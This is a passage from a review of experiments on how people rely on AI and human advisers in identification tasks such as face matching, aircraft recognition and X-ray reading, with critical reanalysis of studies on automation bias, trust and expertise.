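Horowitz and Kahn expected people who felt confident in their ability at the task to take less advice, and the results matched this. Respondents who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Among those with perfect scores, the rate was about 20 per cent when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. However, people followed advice from a well-tested human analyst about 24 per cent of the time, whatever their practice score.

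By a rough calculation, chance accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in practice scores. Guessing on all five rounds would produce an average score of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the actual figures were 2.65 and 1.21. But respondents saw their results, so many of those with perfect scores probably felt more capable than they were. The finding therefore suggests that feeling competent makes people reject advice even when they have little skill to justify it. The result from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju is consistent with this.

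Overall, a claim of extensive testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm and 1.6 points when the adviser was human. Horowitz and Kahn also measured trust in AI through seven statements, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister" and "Artificial intelligence is exciting". The algorithm's description made little difference to people with below-average trust, but those with above-average trust switched substantially more often when it was described as well tested than when it was described as still in testing. Evidence about a system's quality may therefore have the least influence on the people most inclined to reject its advice.

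Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people with warmer views of AI follow it more. In their averages, people with the lowest trust switched least. But when they adjust for background and other characteristics, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative in all four models, and clearly so in one. Unless higher values on that variable stand for colder views, this means that people with warmer views switched slightly less than others with the same background. The survey is therefore poor evidence on whether general trust leads to greater reliance.

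### Do people who trust a system use it better?

The face-matching experiment on trust mentioned earlier gives a clearer answer, because its participants had advice from a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. They first judged 40 pairs of faces alone. They then saw three examples of the system's answers, one of them wrong, and rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, each from 0 to 10. Finally, they judged 40 more pairs with the system's help.

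The more people's trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they tended to improve with its help, with a moderate correlation of 0.32. The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible, so cutting mistakes from 14 to 7 scored 50 per cent, as did cutting them from 4 to 2. When asked directly, 130 people said they trusted the system to help them, and their median improvement was 10 percentage points. The 30 who said they did not trust it had a median improvement of 6.25 points. The 25 people who thought they were better than the system achieved a median of 22 per cent of their possible improvement, compared with 60 per cent for everyone else.

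Those 25 people had little basis for their opinion. They had been no more accurate than the others when working alone, and across the whole experiment, people's confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to how well they did.

Participants who trusted the system overruled an average of 1.06 of the two wrong labels they each saw, compared with 1.33 for those who did not trust it. Without labels, both groups had got about 1.55 out of 2 such pairs right. Those who trusted the system therefore made about a quarter of an error more per person on these pairs, which is less than 1 percentage point over 40 pairs. They more than made up for this by accepting more correct advice. The balance could be different at a border where every missed impostor matters.

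### Favourable attitudes and worthless advice

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. At Lancaster University, they asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated. The researchers chose faces that between 64 and 84 per cent of earlier participants had classified correctly. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for the rest. Participants did not know that the prediction was right for half of the faces.

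The advice was not good enough to improve accuracy on average. Accuracy was 66 per cent with "AI" predictions and 67 per cent with "human" ones, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier group that saw no predictions. Participants agreed with the AI on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the humans on 46.9, a difference too small to show a preference for either.

People agreed with 76 per cent of the right predictions and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, which Pearson and colleagues find encouraging and take as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. But a person who ignored every prediction and classified 67 per cent of faces correctly would agree with 67 per cent of the right predictions and 33 per cent of the wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, the guidance raised agreement by about 9 points when it was right and 10 points when it was wrong. People moved towards the predictions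 about as much either way, so these figures are not evidence that they could tell which predictions to believe.

After the task, participants completed a questionnaire about the benefits and dangers of AI. Those who worried less about the dangers did worse. Among people with AI predictions, each one-point drop in worry on the five-point scale was associated with a d′ 0.19 lower, against an average of 0.87. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that would mean a fall in accuracy from about 67 to 63 per cent. Views about the benefits made no reliable difference.

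The data do not support the natural explanation that people who were relaxed about AI followed it blindly. Pearson and colleagues describe their criterion, c, as a tendency to call faces real. But they calculate it as Berger and colleagues do, counting agreement with a right prediction as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm. Their c therefore measures a tendency to follow the guidance, and its average of −0.28 means that people tended to accept the AI's predictions. If relaxed participants had accepted more of these predictions, whether right or wrong, their c should have been lower, but attitudes to AI had no reliable relationship with c.

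Pearson and colleagues also suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because the link between attitudes and d′ was statistically significant in the AI group but not in the human group. That comparison does not test whether the link differed between the groups. The estimate was −0.15 for all participants together and −0.19 for the AI group, so the relationship was probably negative in the human group as well. People with fewer worries about AI may have been somewhat worse at spotting AI-generated faces, or less attentive, whatever the source of their guidance.

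Participants' reports of how they used the guidance were of limited value. Those who said they always used it agreed with it, on average, on only 49.7 of the 80 faces. The reports were still somewhat related to accuracy, which was 62 per cent among those who said they always used the guidance, 67 per cent among those who said they sometimes used it and 70 per cent among those who said they did not use it.

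### Whether trust helps depends on the system

The two experiments do not conflict, because the AI's advice was so different in each. Suppose a typical participant in each experiment had followed the AI in ten more of the cases where they disagreed with it, without knowing which of those cases it had got right. The next table assumes that people and the AI made their mistakes independently.

| | Matching faces | Spotting AI-generated faces |
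|---|---|---|
| Person's accuracy alone | 82% | 67% |
| AI's accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| How often the AI is right when they disagree | 81% | 33% |
| Effect of following it in ten more disagreements | about 6 more right answers | about 3 fewer right answers |

The same willingness to follow AI therefore helped people in the first experiment but hurt them in the second. The experiments also differed in the attitudes they measured, since people in the face-matching experiment rated a particular system whose accuracy they knew, while the Lancaster questionnaire measured attitudes to AI in general. Trust in a system known to be 95 per cent accurate is partly a correct belief about that system, whereas a general lack of worry about AI is not based on the system being used.

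*Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which people reviewed AI-generated suggestions and could correct them. Their existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptical people detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Neither a bonus payment nor the accuracy of the AI's first few suggestions made a meaningful difference. The purpose of the task was to find errors, which favours people who expect them. A sceptic who questions the labels of a nearly perfect face-recognition system has far fewer errors to find and many more correct labels to change by mistake.

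An attitude that suits one generation of a system may also be wrong for the next. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and fail to look for its errors. Later the technology improves but people's trust lags behind, so they use it too little. He expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The aircraft survey offers only limited support for that, since its clearest finding is that people with a moderate background in AI switched more than people with a low one.

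Horowitz illustrates the danger with a case from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz fears that an officer with too much confidence in AI would be less likely to suspect an error. But while general scepticism would have led to the right decision in Petrov's case, it would have led to the wrong one on the USS Vincennes, where the crew overruled a system that was right.

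### What sort of knowledge would help?

"AI literacy" covers many things, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, 121 participants answered eight such questions on a seven-point scale. These included whether they could use AI skilfully in their daily work, whether they followed ethical principles and how often they used tools like ChatGPT. Only one was about AI's limitations. The researchers used seven of the eight questions for their score, which averaged 5.17 out of 7.

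The researchers dropped the eighth question, the only negatively worded one, because answers to it barely correlated with answers to the others. Fifteen people agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues, probably because some had misread the question. A self-rated score is poorly suited to testing the Dunning-Kruger interpretation, because someone who overrates their understanding of AI will also overrate it on the questionnaire.

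Knowing how to use a chatbot, or what reinforcement learning is, does little to help a person decide whether two faces match. Knowing how a particular system fails is more likely to help. For example, if the people who saw similarity scores in Carragher and Hancock's experiment had known that the system's mistakes tend to have scores near the threshold, they could have doubted it only on the few borderline pairs.

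## How do an adviser's identity, stated skill and record change reliance?

People tend to follow whichever adviser they believe is better at the task. If experimenters describe the human as an expert and the algorithm in modest terms, people usually follow the human more, but the preference often reverses if they describe the human as ordinary. Whether the machine is called "AI", "algorithm" or "computer" seems to matter much less. People trust an adviser less after an obvious mistake, and a long run of correct answers probably makes them more likely to accept a wrong one.

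### Producing aversion and appreciation with the same task

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, tried to produce both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation by changing only how they introduced the advisers. Paid online workers on Mechanical Turk answered each question with a number from 0 to 100, saw an adviser's suggestion and answered again. Some questions were factual, such as the length of a red line or the percentage of purple in a mixed colour. Others asked how many people in 100 would find one painting more creative than another.

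Software generated every suggestion by taking the participant's first answer and adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9, so the suggestions were equally good whatever name appeared beside them. Hou and Jung then measured how far people moved towards the suggestion, with 0 per cent as no change and 100 per cent as full acceptance.

In the first experiment, the human adviser was another Mechanical Turk worker and the machine adviser was an AI with a grand name, such as "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. People moved 57 per cent of the way towards the AI's suggestions and 45 per cent towards the worker's. In the second experiment, the human adviser was a group of experts with years of experience, and the machine adviser was an algorithm that combined the answers of several Mechanical Turk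 workers. People moved 58 per cent of the way towards the experts' suggestions and 45 per cent towards the algorithm's.

Participants also rated each adviser's expertise on a scale from 3 to 21. The AI scored 15.4 against 12.4 for the worker, while the experts scored 16.6 against 13.2 for the algorithm. After Hou and Jung accounted for these ratings, it made no reliable difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine. They conclude that perceived competence explains both results. That is plausible, but participants rated the advisers after using their advice, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed it.

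A third experiment compared six advisers, using only factual questions. Each of the 129 participants received advice from one human and one machine.

| Adviser | Description | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Years of experience | 69% |
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 61% |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% |
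| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 51% |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% |
| Mechanical Turk worker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 41% |

Comparing only the AI with the worker would have shown algorithm appreciation, comparing only the algorithm with the experts would have shown aversion, and comparing only the AI with the experts would have shown no clear difference. Averaged across all three descriptions, the machines had slightly more influence than the humans (56 against 52 per cent), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

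The averages for the three humans differed by up to 28 points, and those for the three machines by only 10. After Hou and Jung corrected for multiple comparisons, the only reliable differences were between the experts and the other two humans. Their results are therefore better evidence that people distinguish between kinds of human adviser than that they distinguish between humans and machines.

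This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed. According to Hou and Jung's review, experiments that found aversion usually compared the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation mostly compared it with other participants, as Logg and colleagues did when people guessed a stranger's weight. In one series of experiments on moral decisions, people generally preferred human judgement, but they preferred the computer when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75 per cent.

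Hou and Jung discarded between 61 and 70 per cent of their recruits in each experiment. Many had failed an attention check or seemed to be moving the slider at random. One rule also removed anyone who moved away from a suggestion by more than half the distance between it and their first answer. Most of these people were probably careless, but the rule would also exclude someone who distrusted an adviser enough to do the opposite. The suggestions were also close to each participant's own answer, so accepting them required only a small change. In face matching, a person who judges two faces to be different and is told "match" has to abandon their answer completely to follow the advice.

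### An expert, a novice and an AI read an X-ray

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to identification. Participants in an online experiment assessed simulated medical X-rays with advice from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and ranked the advisers' reliability in the same order. Comparing the AI only with the novice would have suggested that people trust AI more than humans.

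In an earlier online experiment, researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin asked 268 people to estimate how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to suggest malignant tissue. The advice supposedly came from an AI that had learned from data, an established decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The researchers told all participants that their adviser was more than 90 per cent reliable. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 82.6 for the colleague, 69.6 for the decision support system and 65.7 for the AI.

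In two more experiments by the same researchers, people assessed loan applications or judged how reactive the contents of chemical containers were. Participants again trusted the colleague more than the AI, by 8 points for loans and 12 points for chemicals. But in the loan experiment, they stayed about equally close to the colleague's and the AI's recommendations. A difference in stated trust may therefore have little effect on what people decide.

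Participants in the loan experiment also said they were more willing to accept an AI adviser (3.7 on a seven-point scale) than a human one (2.8) as the only judge of their own application. This is a reason to doubt that they simply disliked machines. The researchers suggest that people value objectivity more when they are the ones being judged.

Doctors may rank these advisers differently. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with advice labelled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other physicians rated advice labelled as the AI's more highly than advice labelled as the human expert's, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Unlike most of the Berlin participants, these physicians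 had the training to judge the advice on its merits, but the label still affected their opinion of it.

### Pilots choosing between a controller and a drone

In military work, an operator may have only seconds to choose between conflicting identifications from a person and a machine. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, studied this choice with 37 student pilots and 37 operational aircrew from French fighter squadrons. The participants, all men, imagined flying a close air support mission, an attack on enemy targets near friendly troops.

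On each trial, participants read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places. One image came from a ground controller, a soldier who guides aircraft to targets, and the other came from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each adviser's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. Participants had five seconds to click on the image they thought showed the target. Each man made 64 choices, four for every combination of labels.

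Marchand and colleagues selected pairs of images in which both fitted the description and people were equally likely to choose either one. The experiment therefore measured which adviser people preferred, but not whether they identified targets correctly, because neither image was objectively right.

| Adviser with the higher stated reliability | Students choosing the human | Operational aircrew choosing the human |
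|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither (equal) | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the adviser with the higher stated reliability. When the stated reliabilities were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, at 60 per cent, but this could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups. Labelling both advisers 20 per cent reliable rather than 90 per cent made no difference.

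Because some earlier research suggested that older and more experienced people were more prone to automation bias, Marchand and colleagues predicted that the operational aircrew would favour the AI. They found the opposite, which they describe as a possible "humanisation" bias.

Choosing the human when both advisers are equally reliable is not an error, so it doesn't count as algorithm aversion. The trials with unequal advisers are more informative, because the images gave no reason to prefer either one and the sensible choice was always the adviser with the higher reliability figure. Both groups rejected that adviser more often when it was the AI. The operational aircrew did so 11 per cent of the time when the human was more reliable and 28 per cent of the time when the AI was. For the students, the figures were 24 and 37 per cent.

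Even so, their preference for the human was weaker when the labels differed. A participant with no preference for either kind of adviser would choose the human in half of the unequal trials, because the human had the higher label in half of them. The operational aircrew chose the human in 58.5 per cent of these trials, 8.5 points above half, compared with 21 points above half when the labels were equal. The students chose the human 6.5 points above half on unequal trials and 10 points above half on equal ones. Both groups seem to have used the adviser's identity mainly when the labels were equal.

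Age and experience were completely confounded in this experiment. The students were aged 20 to 28 and knew such missions only in theory, while the operational aircrew were aged 29 to 46 and had flown them. The aircrew might have preferred the human because of their age, their training, their years of working with ground controllers or a stronger sense of the danger to friendly troops. They may also have chosen the human because, having relied on controllers in action, they found it hard to believe that one was only 20 per cent reliable, as the label stated.

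Participants also had to attack one of the two places, even when both advisers were labelled 20 per cent reliable. A real crew would presumably want to call off the attack or ask for more information, so the participants' choices on those trials are weak evidence of how they would act in the air.

In a prediction task described in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people instead preferred the algorithm. Although participants knew that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, 66 per cent delegated the decision to the algorithm. The figure rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. They also followed algorithmic recommendations more closely than nearly identical human ones. Even when people are told that both advisers are equally accurate, they may therefore prefer either one, depending on who they are, the task and who the human adviser is.

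Stated reliability clearly influenced the pilots. However, Kokje and colleagues found no reliable effect of stated accuracy on face matching, and a claim of extensive testing barely changed switching in the aircraft survey. One likely reason for the difference is that the pilots had little other evidence. They also saw two reliability figures side by side, which made them easy to compare. People matching faces can examine the faces themselves, so they may pay less attention to a general statement about the software.

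### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A common explanation for algorithm aversion is that people hold machines to a higher standard. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, called this the "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines do not make mistakes. People already expect human advisers to err, but a machine's mistake contradicts this schema and may lead them to conclude that the machine is broken or useless. The theory predicts that people initially trust a machine more than a human but lose more trust in it after an error.

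Dzindolet and her co-authors proposed this schema to explain the results of three visual detection experiments with nearly 275 students. The students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. They also generally tended to rely on themselves. The researchers inferred the schema from the gap between the students' opinions and behaviour rather than observing it directly.

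Later researchers divided the schema into two beliefs. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, these are a high expectation of automation's performance and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors. Someone who expects a face-recognition system to be right 99 times in 100 can accept one mistake, whereas someone with the all-or-none belief may stop using the system.

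In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to help them decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation also increased reliance where it was unwarranted.

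These students reacted much like participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, who avoided a model after watching it make mistakes. But people would probably also lose some trust in a human who made mistakes. To test the schema, researchers need to show participants the same failure by a human and an automated adviser and compare how much trust participants lose in each.

### After an obvious mistake

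The Berlin researchers made this comparison in all three experiments. Each participant assessed ten cases, and half the participants received a plainly wrong recommendation on the seventh. In the X-ray version, 59 per cent of the image was bright enough to suggest malignant tissue, but the adviser put the figure at 8 per cent and called the scan safe. In the loan version, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

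Participants who had seen the mistake rated the adviser as less reliable. The theory predicts a larger fall for the AI than for the human colleague, but none of the experiments showed this difference. People were about equally forgiving of a human expert, an AI and an older decision support system.

The fall in perceived reliability was also modest. In the loan experiment, people who had seen no mistake estimated that the adviser was 86 per cent reliable, while those who had seen one estimated 83 per cent. Its true reliability over the ten cases was 100 and 90 per cent respectively. Both groups therefore underestimated the adviser, although they knew it was supposed to be more than 90 per cent reliable. People also underestimated the adviser in the other two experiments, with average estimates of 77 per cent for X-rays and 75 per cent for chemicals. *Decision-making efficiency with aided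 information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids and suggests that the perfect automation schema may be responsible, but the schema can't easily explain low estimates from people who saw no error.

But the instructions may have prevented the schema from operating. One mistake in ten cases is close to what a person would expect after reading that an AI is "more than 90 per cent reliable". Trust might have fallen further if the experimenters had led people to expect perfection.

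The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Participants who saw the mistake departed further from the recommendations on average, but the researchers calculated this over all ten cases, including the seventh, where rejecting the advice was correct. The measure therefore doesn't show whether people followed the adviser less closely after the mistake.

The researchers excluded participants who copied the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people trusted the adviser too much or weren't paying attention. By their counts, this removed 32 of the 150 people who saw the mistake in the X-ray experiment (21 per cent), and 77 of 450 across all three experiments (17 per cent). The results on lost trust therefore describe only people who at least partly resisted the mistake, and leave out any severe automation bias.

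The 2023 X-ray experiment followed the same people for longer, giving them perfect advice, then advice with errors, then perfect advice again. Their trust and reliance rose, fell and recovered, and they were again no less forgiving of the AI than of the expert or the novice. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define the pattern as lower trust in AI than in human experts throughout, with a similar fall after failure and a slow recovery.

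The newer experiments contradict the idea that machines start with an advantage over human experts and then lose it after a single error. The older results may still hold when the human adviser is an ordinary person. In the 2023 experiment, people trusted the AI more than the novice, but errors again reduced trust in the AI no more than trust in the human.

### After a long run of correct answers

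An adviser's successes can also cause mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested this in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, using labels modelled on the screens that border officers use to supervise automated passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which did not match. Each pair had a green "same" label, a red "different" label or a yellow "unresolved" label.

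In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent were unresolved. Participants knew that most labels were right and some were wrong. In the first experiment, they were told to ignore the labels, and in the second, to check each pair carefully before answering.

In the third experiment, the students had a reason to trust the labels. No label was wrong in the first 140 trials, and after each answer in the first 70, the students learned whether the faces matched. The last 70 trials included wrong labels. The table shows how much less accurate people were when a label was wrong than when it was right.

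| Experiment | Loss on matching pairs | Loss on non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Told to check carefully | 18 points | 22 points |
| Told to check carefully, after 140 trials without a wrong label | 25 points | 39 points |

Even the students who were trying to ignore the labels did not fully succeed. Among those told to check carefully, accuracy on non-matching pairs was 70 per cent when the label was "different", 69 per cent when it was "unresolved" and only 48 per cent when it was "same". Wrong labels therefore harmed their accuracy far more than correct labels helped it.

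The students in the second experiment still rejected 15 per cent of correct labels on matching pairs and 30 per cent on non-matching pairs. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that seeing wrong labels early on had made the students wary, so they removed wrong labels from the start of the third experiment.

The larger losses in that experiment suggest that a good record makes people more likely to follow a wrong label, but the evidence is weaker than the 39-point figure makes it seem. Each student saw only one non-matching pair with a wrong label in the last 70 trials, so accuracy on such pairs was calculated from only 30 answers. When Fysh and Bindemann combined matching and non-matching pairs, accuracy with wrong labels in that experiment was reliably lower than in the first experiment, but not reliably lower than in the second. The second is the better comparison because only it had similar instructions.

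Tiredness may also have contributed. Fysh and Bindemann used only the last 70 trials for the third experiment's results, but averaged the other two experiments over all 210. They cite earlier evidence that people become worse at spotting non-matching faces during a long session. Consistent with this, the students in the third experiment did worse on non-matching pairs overall, not only on those with wrong labels.

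The students were not necessarily unreasonable to follow the labels after such a good record. In the first 70 trials, they saw 56 "same" or "different" labels and learned that all were right. A standard way to estimate a success rate from a run of successes is to add one success and one failure to the record, which gives 57 out of 58, or 98 per cent. The labels' accuracy then fell to 75 per cent in the last 70 trials without warning, so students who kept trusting them were relying on a record that no longer matched the system's accuracy.

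The same could happen when a police force moves its cameras to a darker street or a border agency installs new software. The operators' experience comes from the old conditions, and if errors are rare, they may take a long time to notice that the system has become worse.

### ChatGPT or a fellow student?

People may also come to a task with opinions about a well-known AI product. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, studied this with 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students read 30 short Japanese news articles. People had written ten, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) had generated ten, and the other ten began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their own. Fu and Hanaki paid them according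 to their accuracy.

Students relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers. In the next table, accuracy is 100 minus the average error in percentage points. Someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 60.3.

| Adviser | First answer | Advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Another student | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

Both groups' final answers were more accurate than either their first answers or the advice. This can happen because combining two imperfect estimates cancels some of their errors. If one person guesses 30 and another guesses 70 when the truth is 50, their average is correct. When an adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes different mistakes, moving roughly halfway towards the advice often works well, so relying more on ChatGPT was not necessarily a bias.

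Unlike Hou and Jung, Fu and Hanaki used real advice from both sources, so the two groups of students saw different numbers as well as different names. For each article, Fu and Hanaki had collected 24 answers from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and they showed each student in the ChatGPT group one at random. They had asked ChatGPT how "real" the news was, which isn't quite the same as asking what share of it a person had written. Their analysis links the ChatGPT group's better results mainly to the quality of the advice rather than its source.

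Students were also more likely to change their first answer when the advice was far from it, but when they did, they moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice. This is another reason for caution about applying Hou and Jung's results to advice that strongly contradicts a person's view.

A later experiment added estimates from experts in linguistics. Students relied more on the experts than on other students, as Hou and Jung's account would predict. Reliance on the experts was lower than reliance on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but higher than reliance on ChatGPT in the later one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed between the two experiments. If they are right, any ranking of ChatGPT against human advisers applies only to a particular time, and one based on GPT-4 may be a poor guide to how people treat newer systems.

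### The word "AI" and beliefs about skill

Calling an adviser "AI" seems to have little effect once people know that it is a machine. In the Berlin experiments, people trusted an AI and a conventional decision support system about equally, although the instructions described the AI as an innovative technology that learned from data. Hou and Jung likewise found no reliable difference in influence between advisers called an AI, an algorithm and a computer.

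Comparing a machine with a human is harder, because people infer different levels of skill from the names even when the descriptions are identical. In Hou and Jung's third experiment, the AI and the Mechanical Turk worker were both described as having beaten most earlier participants. People still rated the AI's expertise higher, at 16.5 against 14.0, and moved further towards its suggestions. They may have thought that a machine would be better at measuring lines and mixing colours. The source can matter very little when people can see the evidence for themselves. In face matching, for example, Howard and colleagues found that labels had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a computer or a person.

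Beliefs about skill can therefore explain most of these differences. People favour experts over novices whether or not a machine is involved, and they usually rank an AI between the two. The operational aircrew are the group most likely to have preferred a human for reasons other than skill, because they chose the human 71 per cent of the time when the stated reliabilities were equal.

People may prefer a human adviser partly because a human can take responsibility. In the Berlin X-ray experiment, participants rated the human colleague 5.1 out of 7 and the AI 2.7 for taking responsibility for their recommendations. A pilot about to attack near friendly troops might prefer a human controller, who would share the blame for a mistake, to an equally accurate drone. To test whether beliefs about skill explain this preference, researchers could ask pilots, before they choose an adviser, how often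 they expect each one to be right. If pilots who expect equal accuracy still prefer the controller, beliefs about skill cannot be the whole explanation.

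## Are trained and professional identifiers less easily misled?

People who are good at an identification task usually make fewer mistakes with AI advice, largely because they make fewer mistakes without it. The evidence that they resist a wrong label better than other people is weaker. Length of service made no measurable difference to how well passport officers checked software results. It is unclear whether education in AI protects people from automation bias, because the study of West Point cadets that raised this hope can't separate the effect of that education from the cadets' greater skill.

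### Skill, experience and training in AI

"Expert" can mean someone who is skilled at identification, has done it professionally for years, or has been trained to use AI. These don't always go together. A border officer may have checked passports for twenty years yet be no better than average at matching faces and know nothing about how the software at the gate fails.

A person's skill affects how much they should rely on an aid's advice. In the earlier example, an aid with 95 per cent accuracy was right in about 83 per cent of its disagreements with a person who was right 80 per cent of the time. If the person is right 90 per cent of the time, that falls to about 68 per cent. The more skilled person should still defer if they have no other information about which answer is right, but deferring improves their accuracy less and overrides more of their correct answers.

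With experience, officers might learn which pictures the software handles badly, or they might stop checking its results after a long run of correct ones. Training in AI could help if it teaches people which results to doubt, but a general warning might only make them reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

Most studies compare a professional group with members of the public, so all three kinds of expertise may differ between the groups at once.

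### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task from the 2022 nine-country survey to 236 West Point cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations. About 45 per cent of the 529 cadets invited took part, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

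The main comparison uses the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice, as published | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all counted trials, including those in which the error was impossible, such as following wrong advice when the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, civilians followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

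The researchers also conclude that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. Both conclusions depend on the last row of the table, which seems to be mislabeled.

### Checking the 45 per cent

The published counts of 1,592 trials for the civilians and 516 for the cadets are too large to cover only trials in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer, as Kahn and colleagues describe them. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved advice from an algorithm, which gives about 1,560 trials with such advice for the civilians and 524 for the cadets. Advice that is right at random contradicts only about half of all first answers, so a count limited to contradictions should have been about half as large.

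The number of rejections is also too high. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have come with correct advice, and the study counts 229 of these, or 89 per cent, as rejections. Because there were only two possible answers, correct advice could contradict a cadet's first answer only if that answer was wrong. The cadets would therefore have had to answer wrongly at first in at least 89 per cent of these trials, although they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right.

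A more likely explanation is that the count includes people who were right from the start. If a cadet correctly said "enemy" and the algorithm agreed, keeping that answer seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice, because the cadet did not switch. Both groups would then be near 45 per cent simply because half of the advice was right and most people kept their answers.

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the true rate. Subtracting the "rejections" from half of the trials leaves about 78 in which civilians switched to correct advice and 29 in which cadets did. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice contradicted civilians' first answers about 382 times and cadets' about 59 times. Civilians would then have rejected about 80 per cent of this advice, and cadets about half. As shares of all trials, these rejections come to about 19 and 6 per cent,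 not the 45 and 44 per cent that the study reports.

These estimates could be well off. If ten more of the cadets' trials had carried right advice, their rejection rate would fall from about half to less than 40 per cent. The calculation also implies that civilians accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would be strange. Perhaps their first answers were better in these rounds than during practice. Still, the earlier finding that cadets rejected right advice about as often as civilians is unreliable, and cadets may have rejected it less often.

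The count of automation bias does not have this problem, because it includes only people who switched to a wrong answer. If anything, it understates the difference between the groups, because only someone who starts out right can be misled in this way, and the cadets probably started out right more often. Based again on the practice scores, wrong advice would have contradicted about 199 right answers from cadets and 414 from civilians. Cadets would have given up about 10 per cent of their right answers and civilians about 35 per cent of theirs.

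### Why did the cadets resist wrong advice?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all cadets some AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians. About 14 per cent answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of everyone in the original survey.

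But people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, once the analysis accounted for which group they belonged to. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, there should have been some sign that it protected individuals within each group too. The two-question quiz and list of apps used to measure this background may be too crude to detect such an effect, but in that case the data also can't support the claim that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

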